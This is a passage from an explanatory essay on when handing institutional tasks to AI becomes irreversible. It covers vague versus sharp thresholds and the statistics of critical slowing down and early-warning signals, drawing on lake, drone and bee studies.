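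Defining "feasible" as having at least a certain chance of success restores a sharp line, but its position depends on the chance people demand. They have to stop after about 415 tasks if they demand a 99% chance, about 450 if they demand 90%, and 499 if they demand 50%. More research could make these figures more accurate, but people would still have to choose which chance to demand.

### A smooth cost and a vague word

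Now suppose there is no feedback and taking back each task costs $1 million, so reversal costs $400 million after 400 tasks and $1 billion after 1,000. People could know all of this and still be unable to say when reversal becomes infeasible, because there is nothing further to find out. As with the hospital that wants its human schedulers back, only a limit on what someone will pay determines the point at which reversal becomes infeasible. If the funders would certainly pay $200 million and certainly not $800 million but have no firm view on $500 million, that point is vague because their limit is.

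The philosopher Hartry Field denies that a rational person can fear having just passed the threshold of old age. This suggests a rough way to tell a vague word from a hidden boundary, which is to ask whether someone could reasonably fear having just crossed the line. It would be strange to worry that reversal became infeasible when its cost rose from $400 million to $401 million. But people can reasonably fear that yesterday's task pushed their institutions past the point of recovery, just as the camel's owner can fear the next straw.

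Vague words and hidden boundaries will often occur together. The definition of a point of no return refers to an acceptable time and cost, and "acceptable" is vague even if the basin boundary is sharp. In the model without shocks, a full reversal after 400 tasks brings x back above 0.7 in 1.6 time units, but a full reversal after 499 tasks takes 6.9. With a deadline of 2 time units, the last reversible stage is exactly 433 tasks, and with a deadline of 3 it is exactly 475. But if people can't raise r above 0, no deadline can move the last reversible stage past 499 tasks.

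### Choosing a line

People can choose a line even where no natural one exists. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a survey article in Philosophy Compass, gives the example of speed limits. A limit of 28 or 32 miles per hour might save as many lives as one of 30, but this doesn't matter as long as the limit is roughly right.

Williams (1995), in *Which slopes are slippery?*, separates two kinds of slippery slope argument. A "horrible result" argument objects to what is at the bottom, while an "arbitrary result" argument objects to the slope itself, because any stopping place on it would be arbitrary. His example of a horrible result involves spare embryos from fertility treatment, which scientists may study for a limited period. Opponents fear that the period will be repeatedly extended until scientists are experimenting on developed embryos. Drawing a line answers the arbitrary result argument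 if there is good reason to have a line somewhere, but it answers the horrible result argument only if people keep to it.

Embryo research has such a line at 14 days, which *Eroding Lines in Embryo Research and Abortion* describes as a compromise between people who disagree about the moral status of embryos. The line has a biological basis, since an embryo can still develop into more than one person before then, but critics called it arbitrary because many other milestones could have been chosen. A comparable line for AI might be the day the last employee trained in the old procedure is due to retire. Anyone can check that date, and losing that employee makes reversal harder, though reversal may not become infeasible on exactly that day.

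A critic could reply that choosing a line changes the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him. Someone who decides that "decapitate" will mean "remove a head" has answered a different question. Similarly, a ministry that defines "irreversible" as "more than 400 tasks" has discovered nothing about reversibility. This is acceptable if reversibility declines smoothly, because there was no exact point to discover. The ministry can judge its definition by whether it is simple, close to ordinary use and helpful in practice.

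Setting a line by declaration is not acceptable if there is a hidden boundary. A slightly wrong speed limit may do little harm because the danger grows gradually with speed, but a wrong weight limit for a bridge can kill people. If a government declares that 600 tasks are safe and its institutions stop recovering after 499, the declaration does not protect them. The chosen line is partly a guess about where the boundary is, so it needs a safety margin, and people need evidence to decide how large that margin should be.

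People may also move the line without noticing. Williams borrows an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman about Han van Meegeren, who forged Vermeers. His forgeries got worse and worse, but experts kept accepting them because they compared each new one with a group that included the earlier forgeries. When the experts compared the latest forgeries with genuine Vermeers alone, they saw how bad the forgeries were. An official who compares each handover of tasks only with last year's arrangements could make the same mistake.

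*Slippery Slope Arguments* describes experiments by the psychologists Adam Corner, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford that support this worry. Participants judged whether a region had enough wild animal species to deserve Outstanding Natural Beauty status. Some said no and then learned that another region with a similar number had received the status. A significant number of them changed their minds about the first region. The participants were comparing simple numbers, so the result may not carry over fully to moral or political decisions. But it is a reason to compare each stage with what an institution could do before it handed over any tasks.

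*Living on a Slippery Slope* argues that even if Williams's reply of drawing a line answers the logical argument, people may still slide down the slope for psychological, social or political reasons. Drawing a line is therefore only part of a defence against a gradual loss of control.

### Vague edges

Another objection to drawing a line is what philosophers call *higher-order vagueness*. Suppose a government divides the 1,000 tasks into a green zone where reversal is clearly feasible, an amber zone of unclear cases and a red zone where it is clearly infeasible. The edges of the amber zone seem just as hard to place as the original line, because the sorites argument can be repeated with "clearly feasible" in place of "feasible". Adding more zones creates more edges with the same problem.

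Some philosophers doubt that borderline cases have further borderline cases without end. Diana Raffman notes that ordinary speakers don't talk about borderline cases of borderline cases, and she found that a minority of fluent speakers will draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that speakers avoid such phrases because they are confusing, but that the phrases still make sense. Fine thinks that most vague words, and perhaps all, have borderline cases of borderline cases.

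If the defenders are right, nobody can work out the correct place for a line from the meaning of "feasible" or even of "clearly feasible". But the line can go anywhere inside the green zone, and some cases are clearly inside it even if its edge is vague. Noon is clearly day even if the start of twilight is uncertain. If everyone agrees that reversal is clearly feasible after 200 tasks, the society can stop there without settling whether the clear cases end at 290 or at 310, though this caution means giving up the benefits of perhaps 100 further tasks.

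Unclear cases also limit what people are entitled to claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a ferry owner who concedes that his ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" also concedes that he doesn't know it is seaworthy. Similarly, a government that can't tell whether it could still work without AI has no basis for assuring the public that reversal is still possible, though it also hasn't shown that the point of no return has passed.

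### Knowing that the point is closer

The objection does show that we cannot identify a single step that ends reversibility. If there is a hidden boundary, the step that crosses it looks like the steps around it. If chance blurs the boundary, no single step decides the outcome. If reversal only gets harder, any step we name reflects our own choice of threshold.

But people can compare two stages without knowing where the line is, just as they can see that a man is losing his hair without knowing how few hairs make him bald. In every example, the society is in a worse position after 450 tasks than after 250. In the model without shocks, recovery from a full reversal takes 2.3 time units after 450 tasks, compared with 0.5 after 250. With shocks, the chance of recovery is 92% instead of almost 100%. In the world without feedback, reversal costs $450 million instead of $250 million.

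How much warning this gives depends on what people measure. The cost rises evenly, so the trend is visible from the beginning. The chance of recovery hardly changes during the first 400 tasks and then falls to 8% over the next 150, so anyone tracking only the success rate of past reversals would see the danger late. The recovery time gives an earlier signal than the chance of recovery, because it triples between the 250th and the 400th task and then more than quadruples by the 499th. But a society could measure recovery time this way only by attempting full reversals, which are expensive and might fail. Researchers who study tipping points hope to get similar information from small disturbances that happen anyway.

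## Critical slowing down and how it is measured

*Critical slowing down* occurs when a system approaches certain kinds of threshold and its rate of recovery from small disturbances falls towards zero. Suppose an office loses its software for a day and its staff clear the backlog within a week. If the same outage takes two weeks to clear a year later, and a month the year after that, the office has become weaker, even though it recovers every time.

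The ecologist Christian Wissel described the effect in 1984 in *A universal law of the characteristic return time near thresholds*. He argued that the return time grows in the same way near a threshold in very different systems. Marten Scheffer and co-authors brought the idea to a wide audience in 2009 with *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, published in *Nature*. They suggested that ecosystems, climates and financial markets could show the same few statistical signs before a sudden shift. If so, people could watch for a threshold without an accurate model of the system. That would be valuable for human control over AI, because nobody has an accurate model of it.

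### Deriving the signal

The equation dx/dt = r + x − x³ shows where the symptoms come from. Let x* be the upper stable state for some value of the driver r, and let y be a small displacement from it. Putting x* + y into the equation and multiplying out gives

dy/dt = −(3x*² − 1)y − 3x*y² − y³

When y is small, y² and y³ are much smaller, so only the first term matters. The displacement then shrinks at a speed proportional to its size, and the factor 3x*² − 1 is the recovery rate. This rate reaches zero at x* = 0.577, where the stable state disappears.

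People can rarely observe the recovery rate directly, but it has two effects that show up in ordinary measurements when small random shocks disturb the system. If the recovery rate is λ, a fraction exp(−λ) of any displacement remains after one time unit. So if the system is measured once per time unit, each deviation from the stable state equals exp(−λ) times the previous one, plus the effect of new shocks. The correlation between each measurement and the one before it, called the *lag-1 autocorrelation*, is therefore exp(−λ).

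The other trace is the variance, or how widely the measurements scatter. Shocks add variance at a constant rate, and recovery removes it at a rate of 2λ times the current variance. The two rates balance when the variance equals the strength of the shocks divided by 2λ.

| Driver r | Stable state x | Recovery rate | Recovery time | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance, as a multiple of shock strength |
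|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| −0.288 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| −0.384 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 12.5 | 0.92 | 6.25 |

Analysts usually look at both variance and autocorrelation because the two respond differently to changes other than slower recovery. If the economy becomes more turbulent and the variance of the shocks doubles, the measured variance also doubles, but the autocorrelation stays the same. A rise in both is therefore better evidence of slower recovery than a rise in variance alone.

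Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, list the assumptions behind this derivation. The system must move slowly towards a threshold where a stable state loses its stability. The shocks must be small and simple in structure. The data must be good, plentiful and frequent enough to estimate the recovery rate. The driver must move steadily in one direction, and the system must be close enough to the threshold for a simple equation to describe it. Du Plessis and colleagues add that it is often unclear how to check whether a real system meets these conditions.

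The last row of the table shows why the shocks have to be small. At r = −0.384, the basin boundary is at 0.55, only 0.05 below the stable state. Shocks of about 0.1 per time unit, as in the earlier example of a blurred boundary, would typically move x about 0.25 from the stable state, so the system would collapse long before anyone could record an autocorrelation of 0.92.

### Why most of the rise comes late

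In the second row, the driver has covered three quarters of the distance to the threshold at −0.385, yet the variance has only about doubled. Over the last quarter, the variance grows more than elevenfold.

This happens because the recovery rate depends on the square root of d, the distance between r and the threshold. In this equation, the rate is roughly 2.6√d near the threshold. The distance has to shrink to a quarter before the rate halves, so the rate falls gently at first and steeply at the end. Mathematicians call this type of threshold, where a stable state meets its basin boundary and both vanish, a *fold*. According to Du Plessis and colleagues, the square-root rule holds near any fold if the shocks are weak and the driver moves slowly.

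The late rise in autocorrelation and variance is a serious drawback for detecting a point of no return. In the earlier example of a delayed correction, people had to decide by the time r reached about −0.17. By then, autocorrelation had risen only from 0.14 at the start to 0.24, and variance from 0.25 to 0.35, with the steep rise coming after that deadline.

Detecting the small early rise requires a very long record. With one measurement per time unit, it takes about 700 measurements in each of two periods to separate 0.14 from 0.24 by two standard errors. Continuous measurement reduces this to about 85 time units per period, but in the example only 17 time units have passed when people must decide.

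If an institution normally recovers from a disturbance in a week, 85 time units are a little over three years; if it normally takes a year to recover, 85 time units are 170 years. The method is therefore best suited to systems that recover much faster than their driver changes. It is poorly suited to legal and educational systems responding to AI, because they recover slowly while AI capabilities change quickly.

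### From measurements to an indicator

*Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) explains how to compute the indicators. It uses simulated data because it is often unclear whether a shift in a real series was a critical transition. In the model, grazing on a stock of vegetation increases steadily over 1,000 time steps. The threshold is at a grazing rate of about 2.60, and the vegetation collapses at about step 970.

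With real data, the analyst must first choose a variable that reflects how the system recovers. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) gradually damaged the propeller blades of small drones and recorded the speed of each rotor, because the flight controller keeps the drone stable by adjusting those speeds. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), a study of waves of forced selling in cryptocurrency markets, uses the logarithm of the price instead of returns, because successive returns in an efficient market are almost uncorrelated and so could not show a rise in memory. In a government office, the number of cases completed each month might look steady because staff work overtime after every disruption, but the size of the backlog would show how long recovery takes.

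The measurements should be evenly spaced, at intervals shorter than the recovery time. Measuring the system in the table only once every five time units would give an autocorrelation of almost zero in the first two rows and 0.67 in the third, so most of the warning would be lost. Dakos and colleagues point out that many monitoring schemes deliberately space out their samples to avoid autocorrelation, which makes their records poorly suited to detecting critical slowing down.

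Next, the analyst removes the trend, because neighbouring values in a series that drifts steadily downwards resemble each other whether or not recovery is slow. Dakos and colleagues subtracted a moving average with a bandwidth of 10% of the series and analysed what was left.

They then took a window half as long as the series, 485 points, and computed the autocorrelation and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) inside it. They moved the window forward one point at a time, repeating the calculation, until the window reached the end of the series. This gave a curve for each indicator over time.

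*Kendall's tau* summarises the trend of such a curve. It is the number of pairs of points in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. The values 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.40 have five rising pairs and one falling pair, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. A tau of 1 means that the curve always rises, and a value near 0 means that it has no overall direction. Dakos and colleagues found a tau of 0.944 for autocorrelation, meaning that about 97% of the pairs were rising.

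A high tau can still arise by chance. Neighbouring windows share 484 of their 485 points, so the curve is smooth and may drift upwards for a long time without any cause. To check for this, analysts create *surrogate* series that resemble the data but come from a process with constant properties and no threshold. Dakos and colleagues generated 1,000 surrogates from a linear model fitted to the detrended data and counted how many had a trend at least as strong as the one in the real data.

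At most one in 1,000 surrogates matched the rise in autocorrelation, and about 7% matched the rise in standard deviation. A third indicator, *skewness*, measures how lopsided the values are, and should change because recovery is weaker on the side facing the basin boundary. It moved in the expected direction, but about 80% of the surrogates showed at least as large a shift, so skewness gave no usable warning even in a simulation with a known threshold.

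The result also depends on how the analyst makes the surrogates. Du Plessis and colleagues describe two other common methods. One splits the series into waves of different lengths and shuffles their timing, and the other cuts it into blocks and rearranges them. Each method preserves only some properties of the data. Shuffling the waves may give a poor comparison if the record has gaps.

### How the settings change the answer

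A short window follows recent changes closely but contains too few points for a precise estimate. With 50 measurements, the standard error of an autocorrelation of 0.40 is about 0.13, so the first two rows of the table would be hard to tell apart. A long window gives a more precise estimate, but it mixes old data with new, so it understates how slow recovery has become.

Detrending has a similar trade-off. A smooth curve that is too stiff leaves part of the trend in the data, which inflates the indicators, while one that is too flexible removes the fluctuations that the indicators measure. Dakos and colleagues repeated their analysis with windows of 25% to 75% of the series and smoothing bandwidths of 5 to 200 steps. The autocorrelation rose under every setting. The standard deviation rose under most of them but fell under some with narrow bandwidths, even though the same collapse was approaching.

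Their series was long and clean, so results from real records may depend more on the settings. *Where does the criticality live?* calls a single choice of settings fragile. For each variable, it tests 39 combinations of detrending window (about 2 to 16 hours) and indicator window (about half an hour to 4 hours) and reports the share that show a significant rise. Reporting the share makes it harder to present one lucky combination as a discovery. But the 39 analyses use the same data, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between 39 independent records.

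Choosing the settings before looking at the result also helps. *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (Van Beers, Kim and colleagues, 2026) derives rules for machines under automatic control. The detrending window should contain at most F/(4f) measurements, where F is the number of measurements per second and f is the frequency below which the controller does its normal work. The indicator window should be at least eight times as long. For a simulated pole balancing on a cart, measured 100 times per second, the rules gave windows of 4 and 32 measurements. They require knowledge of the machine's normal behaviour, and no comparable rule exists for a ministry or an economy.

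Du Plessis and colleagues warn that averaging data, filling gaps and merging records from different instruments can all change the variance and autocorrelation before the analysis begins. For instance, if an agency replaced its weekly counts with a four-week moving average, the autocorrelation would rise sharply even if the agency's work hadn't changed.

Even careful settings may not help if the wrong variable is measured. *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) applies the procedure of Dakos and colleagues to a system of cloud-cover equations with a tipping point. The autocorrelation never trended upwards, and the variance did so only for the fraction of sky under cloud, so records of the other variables would have shown no warning.

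### Deliberate disturbances, flickering and spatial patterns

In 2007, Egbert van Nes and Marten Scheffer proposed disturbing the system on purpose and timing its recovery, instead of waiting for shocks. This measures the recovery rate directly, without a long record or assumptions about the shocks. In the model, someone could push x down by 0.05 and measure how much of the displacement is left after one time unit. About 14% would remain at r = 0, and about 40% at r = −0.288.

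The test itself can cause the collapse. At r = −0.384, the same push would take x from 0.60 to 0.55, just below the basin boundary, and the system would not come back. The pushes therefore have to get smaller as recovery slows, but very small pushes are hard to distinguish from the ordinary shocks.

*Flickering* is a different symptom, which appears when shocks are strong enough to push the system temporarily into the other stable state before it reaches the threshold. Dakos and colleagues simulated this with stronger shocks over 10,000 time steps. After about step 2,000, visits to the overgrazed state became increasingly frequent. The standard deviation rose until about step 8,000, then fell because the vegetation was spending most of its time in the overgrazed state. An analyst relying on rising variance would therefore have seen the warning sign weaken as the shift was becoming permanent.

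Unlike slowing down, flickering shows that a second state exists. But Dakos and colleagues note that methods for detecting flickering are not early warnings in the strict sense, because the system has already changed state several times by then. *Echoes Before Collapse* (2025) uses deep learning to detect flickering automatically.

*Early Warning Signals of Ecological Transitions* explains that slow recovery can affect spatial patterns as well as changes over time. When neighbouring patches of vegetation influence each other and each recovers slowly, a disturbance has time to spread, so neighbours become more alike and differences across the landscape grow. A single map can then partly replace a long record. For AI, this suggests comparing many similar institutions, such as 200 town councils, in the same year. The comparison would work only if the councils were similar enough in other ways,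 and spatial correlation would mean little unless they influenced one another.

### Classifiers trained on simulated transitions

Slowing down also occurs when no sudden shift is coming. In the equation dx/dt = sx − x², where x cannot be negative, the stable state is x = s and the recovery rate is also s. If s falls from 2 to 0.92 and then to 0.08, the autocorrelation rises from 0.14 to 0.40 and then to 0.92, as in the table. But x declines smoothly to zero, and if s rises again before x reaches zero, x climbs back along the same path. The indicators look the same here as in the table's example, although only that example involves hysteresis.

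In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021) tried to supply this missing information by training a neural network on many simulated series, some of which approached a threshold. For a new series, the network gives probabilities for three kinds of threshold and for no threshold. The three kinds are the fold, which leads to a sudden shift; the Hopf bifurcation, where steady behaviour gives way to oscillations; and the transcritical bifurcation, which includes the smooth decline in the example above. The network should work on systems outside its training data because very different systems behave similarly near the same kind of threshold.

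In *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions*, Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues (2022) trained a similar network called EWSNet. In *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning*, Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to five kinds of threshold in systems that change in separate steps, such as from one heartbeat to the next.

Newer methods try to estimate how far away the threshold is. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (Zhuge, Li and Chen, 2025) presents a neural network meant to predict where the transition will occur, even from irregularly spaced measurements. The network needs values of the driver as well as of the system. This makes it difficult to apply to AI, where it is unclear how to put the driver on a single scale.

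In *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026) present TipPFN, a network trained on about a million simulated tasks. It estimates a system's relative distance to the threshold, which falls from 1 when the system is far away to 0 at the threshold. It can also use up to three example episodes from the same system, some of which may end in a transition. Sevinchan and colleagues compared methods on 15 sets of time series, 12 of them purely simulated. Their score is the probability that a method ranks a series approaching a transition above one that is not, so guessing gives 0.5. The trend in variance scored 0.57 on average, and Bury and colleagues' 2021 network scored 0.61. TipPFN scored 0.86 with two example episodes and 0.68 with none.

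The team that developed TipPFN ran this comparison, and several of its members work for the company Kausable, so an independent test would be more convincing. The team also used windows of at most 128 measurements and had to stretch the data to fit the older networks, which need at least 500. For human control over AI, the drop from 0.86 to 0.68 matters more than these limitations. The lower score is the relevant one because nobody can supply records of earlier societies that lost control to AI, and even that score comes mostly from simulated systems much simpler than a society.

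Du Plessis and colleagues report that such networks remain prone to false alarms on data unlike their training data. They also note that some networks output a transition probability of 1 well before the transition, and that it is unclear what this means when the trend in the driver could still change. A government that read this figure as certainty might stop trying to prevent the transition while it still could.

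### What a rising signal leaves open

None of the basic indicators measures how far a system is from the threshold. Van Beers and colleagues say the indicator for their drones is relative, so they need to compare it with a record of normal behaviour. If a system was already close to the threshold when the record began, it may collapse before the indicator visibly changes. A country that began monitoring its institutions only after decades of delegation would have this problem.

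In the simulations of the pole on a cart, a single autocorrelation reading revealed little about the danger of a fall, because the same value occurred at different levels of risk. When van Beers, Kim and colleagues strengthened the force that topples the pole, the autocorrelation rose from 0.74 at normal strength to 0.79 at double strength and 0.83 at two and a half times normal strength. At triple strength, the pole fell in 98% of runs. When they instead made the cart lighter, the autocorrelation was also 0.79 at 0.2 kg, but the pole had already fallen in 1% of runs, and at 0.1 kg it fell every time. The autocorrelation did not come close to its theoretical limit of 1 in either set of runs before the pole began to fall regularly.

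The signal does not identify the cause either. Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues compare it to a pain in the ankle, which is a reason to be careful but does not show what is wrong. On one drone, damage to the rear rotors raised the autocorrelation more than damage to the front ones. They thought the battery was probably responsible, since it sat towards the back and made the rear rotors work harder. They could suggest this because they knew how the drone was built. If courts began to recover more slowly from disruptions, the indicator alone could not show whether the reason was reliance on AI, a shortage of judges or a new law.

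Estimating the date of the threshold crossing requires still more assumptions. Near a fold, the square of the recovery rate falls linearly if the driver moves at a constant speed, so an analyst can extend the line to zero. From the first two rows of the table, this puts the threshold at r = −0.365, close to the true value of −0.385. An analyst who wrongly assumed a Hopf bifurcation, near which the rate itself falls linearly, would extend the same two measurements to r = −0.53 and expect far more time than there is.

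Du Plessis and colleagues describe other ways this extrapolation can fail. The driver may speed up or turn back, a different part of the system may become the slowest to recover, or a small transition may come before the large one. More data near the threshold may not make the extrapolation reliable. In the simulations in *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown* (Brock and Carpenter, 2012), the indicators generally rose before a transition but became very uncertain close to it.

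Even a correct date for the threshold would not be the date of the point of no return. Du Plessis and colleagues recommend forecasts with a fixed horizon, such as whether a system will tip within the next 20 years, instead of a single date. Unlike a warning without a date, such a forecast can turn out to be wrong, so people can test the method behind it. The level that triggers an alarm should depend on the consequences of a false alarm compared with those of a missed one.

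## How well the warning signals have performed

The warning signals work in simulations with a known threshold and a long record. Testing them on real systems is harder, because researchers have to observe a system approaching a threshold and also know what would have happened otherwise. The clearest results come from experiments in which researchers pushed a system towards the threshold.

### Two experiments on Peter Lake

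Peter Lake and Paul Lake in northern Michigan were one hourglass-shaped lake until an earthen dike divided it for experiments. According to *Time scale of resilience loss*, a study of data from the site, Peter Lake covers 2.7 hectares and Paul Lake 1.7, and water flows from Paul Lake into Peter Lake. Researchers can therefore change Peter Lake without affecting Paul Lake, the *reference* they leave unchanged for comparison. If an indicator rises only in Peter Lake, the cause is probably the experiment rather than something the lakes share, such as the weather, which would probably explain a rise in both.

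Stephen Carpenter and co-authors studied the two lakes in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (*Science*, 2011). At the start, small fish that eat animal plankton dominated Peter Lake. Over three years, the team gradually added largemouth bass, which eat the small fish. When small fish become scarce, animal plankton can multiply and eat more of the algae, so the food web reorganises. The team tracked the algae by measuring chlorophyll, their green pigment. Warning signals appeared in Peter Lake more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

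That lead time is measured to the end of the change. The experiment supports the theory, but it doesn't show that anyone could have stopped the shift in time, because the signals appeared while the food web was already reorganising and nobody tried to stop it.

Michael Pace and co-authors tested this in a 2015 experiment, published in 2017 as *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings*. From 1 June, they fertilised Peter Lake daily with phosphorus and nitrogen to produce a bloom of algae. Paul Lake, the reference, received no nutrients, and a third lake received them throughout. Each day, the team updated the indicators for Peter Lake and tested statistically whether they had diverged from those for Paul Lake. They stopped adding nutrients to Peter Lake once the evidence passed a limit they had set in advance.

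Total phosphorus in Peter Lake peaked at 39 micrograms per litre, compared with the usual 10 to 15. After the nutrient additions stopped, the algae declined quickly and the lake became similar to Paul Lake again, while a large bloom formed in the third lake. Pace said in a University of Virginia news release (2017) that the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom.

Two weeks were enough because the researchers could stop the nutrients at once and algae respond within days. A government that has to change farming practices upstream may need years. Pace said that early warnings can help manage blooms if people can cut nutrients or treat the algae quickly, but that reducing nutrients from the start would be better.

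The lake recovered as soon as the supply stopped, so it had not passed a point of no return, and over a single summer it may not have had one. One intervention in one lake is also too little to estimate how often such an alarm would be false. However, spatial indicators support the result. Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, found that differences between places within an enriched lake also changed before a bloom, as theory predicts, while a lake without added nutrients showed no such change.

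### Damaged drones

An experimenter can repeat a damage test far more often on a drone than on a lake. The drone study described earlier, published in its final form as *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2026), is also unusual because it concerns systems under active control, in which the controller can hide a growing weakness by compensating more strongly.

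The team cut pieces from the tip of one propeller on an autonomous drone. With about 30% of the blade missing, the drone consistently lost control and shot upwards. With 15% missing, this happened occasionally, during demanding manoeuvres. With 10% missing, the drone followed its course almost as well as an undamaged one, so the damage was not apparent from its flying. The analysis covers 247 flights of about a minute each, with 0%, 10% or 15% damage.

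For each flight, the team took the typical autocorrelation of each of the four rotor speeds, giving four readings per flight. A random reading from a damaged drone was higher than a random reading from a healthy one with probability 0.59 at 10% damage and 0.76 at 15%, where 0.5 would mean the readings contained no information about damage. The uncertainty is only about 0.04 or 0.05 either way, so damage clearly raised autocorrelation.

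A single reading would still make a poor alarm. If healthy and damaged readings followed bell curves of equal width, an alarm set to go off for 5% of healthy readings would go off for only about 9% of readings at 10% damage and 26% at 15%. The actual damaged readings were more spread out, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends estimating this balance between missed events and false alarms before relying on a signal. It found that detection can be difficult even when a system meets all the assumptions behind the indicators.

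Two features of the drone study probably make the signal look weaker than it is. Each comparison includes the three undamaged rotors, whose readings changed little, because in practice nobody would know in advance which rotor was failing. The 247 flights also exclude those that ended in a crash, so the most unstable flights are missing.

Wind made the signal less clear. With a large fan on, the team could still see the effect of 15% damage but had difficulty telling 10% damage from the effects of the wind. Institutions pose the same difficulty because the shocks that hit them vary in strength from year to year.

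The team also tested a similar drone with a human pilot and different control software. It could still hover with 55% of a blade missing, and its autocorrelation also rose with damage. How close a drone is to failure therefore depends on its controller as well as the amount of damage. Similarly, two agencies might delegate the same share of their work to AI but differ greatly in how well they could cope with a failure.

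The indicator is only relative, so the team could not have told from a raised reading alone whether control would fail at 15%, 30% or 55% damage. They could interpret the readings because they had flown the drones until the drones failed, a test that nobody can run on a country.

In September 2026, van Beers and colleagues reported a smaller follow-up with five flights per condition, measuring damage as the percentage of thrust one rotor had lost. In calm hover, the autocorrelation was clearly higher at a loss of 21.5% but no different from normal at 14.5%. When the drone flew a figure of eight, the rise was already visible at 14.5%, although the drone still followed its course well. At 21.5%, the drone crashed in three of the five figure-of-eight flights and repeatedly shot upwards in the other two.

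The researchers argue that readings from relaxed flight can reveal a danger that would appear only under strain. Their simulations support this. With one rotor's thrust reduced by 80%, a simulated drone failed every figure of eight, but it could still hover at a 90% loss, and its readings while hovering rose as the loss grew. In the real flights, however, hovering gave no warning at a 14.5% loss, and at the next level tested the drone could no longer fly the harder course. Five flights per condition are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that people who check an institution only in quiet periods could miss a weakness visible in busy ones.

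### Monitored lakes

The researchers in these experiments controlled what changed and had a healthy system for comparison, but people who manage ordinary lakes usually have neither advantage. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested the indicators under these harder conditions, using long plankton records from nine lakes around the world.

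The researchers first had to decide which lakes had crossed the kind of threshold the indicators are meant to detect. For the plant plankton and the animal plankton in each lake, they looked for a sudden break over time, a matching break when they compared plankton with temperature and nutrients, two distinct states, and signs of hysteresis. Only four of the 18 plankton groups met all these conditions. Several others changed suddenly but failed at least one test. In some lakes, the plant and animal plankton changed in different ways, so whether the lake seemed to have crossed a threshold depended on which group the researchers observed.

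They then applied the indicators to 44 series that were approaching such a transition and 242 that were not. To remove trends and seasons, they used whichever method gave the indicators the best chance of success, which no manager could do in advance. The best approach combined several kinds of plankton and kept adding new measurements to the old ones instead of using a window of fixed length. It classified a yearly series correctly with probability 0.71, but the uncertainty range was 0.47 to 0.87, so even this approach may be no better than guessing. For the standard moving window, applied to one kind of plankton at a time, the probability was 0.29 on yearly data.

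EWSNet, the neural network trained on simulated transitions, did no better. O'Brien and colleagues tried one version trained on data rescaled to a common range and another trained on unscaled data. Smita Deb, who was first author on the paper that introduced EWSNet, also worked on the lake study, so hostility to the method is unlikely to explain the result.

| Version of EWSNet | Data | Warned when a transition was coming | Warned when none was coming |
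|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | monthly | 92% | 80% |
| Unscaled | yearly | 88% | 94% |
| Rescaled | monthly | 12% | 23% |
| Rescaled | yearly | 8% | 3% |

The unscaled version looks excellent in the third column because it warned about most series, whether or not they were approaching a transition. In a set of 44 series with a transition and 242 without, the rates in the first row would produce about 40 correct warnings and 194 false ones. A warning would raise the chance that a series was approaching a transition only from 15% to 17%.

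Limits in the data and methods may partly explain the poor results. After the team removed the data from after each transition, the yearly records covered 9 to 30 years, with a median of 17. The team tested each kind of plankton without knowing which kinds should show slower recovery, and did not adapt EWSNet to each lake. They also call their classification of the lakes a "best guess", since only experiments or a good model could confirm it. But a manager would face the same problems, so the study is a fair test of applying the indicators without detailed knowledge of the system.

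O'Brien and colleagues conclude that ecologists should focus less on critical transitions and measure the loss of stability more generally. A manager has reason to worry if a lake becomes less stable, whether or not a second stable state exists.

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a similar result for honey bees. It compares colonies that collapsed with colonies that survived and finds no actionable warning in hive temperature. The study separates four questions that a single success rate would hide: whether a sudden shift is plausible in the system, whether such a shift would produce the signal, whether the signal would be detectable in realistic data, and whether it distinguishes colonies that collapse from those that survive.

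### The bias from studying only collapses

Many other studies have examined only systems that did collapse. Their flaw resembles an error in a California criminal trial. A mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a witness's description, and the lower courts treated this as proof of guilt. But several people in a city of millions might match, so a match alone does not make innocence just as improbable. The state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968, and the error became known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

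Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, found the same error in tests of warning signals. Someone watching a lake wants to know the probability of a collapse, given that a signal has appeared. A study of past collapses gives the probability of a signal, given a collapse. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(collapse | signal) = P(signal | collapse) × P(collapse) / P(signal)

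The last term is the probability of seeing a signal in any system, including those that survive. A researcher who studies only systems that collapsed cannot estimate it.

The bias can also create a signal where no threshold is approaching. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that returns to its normal size after small losses but dies out if it falls below a certain number. They kept all conditions constant, so the population never moved closer to losing its stable state. In some runs, an unlucky series of deaths still drove it to extinction. For 266 of these runs, they calculated the variance and autocorrelation over the 500 measurements before each collapse. Rising trends were more common in these runs than in the full set of simulations, even though all of them followed the same rules.

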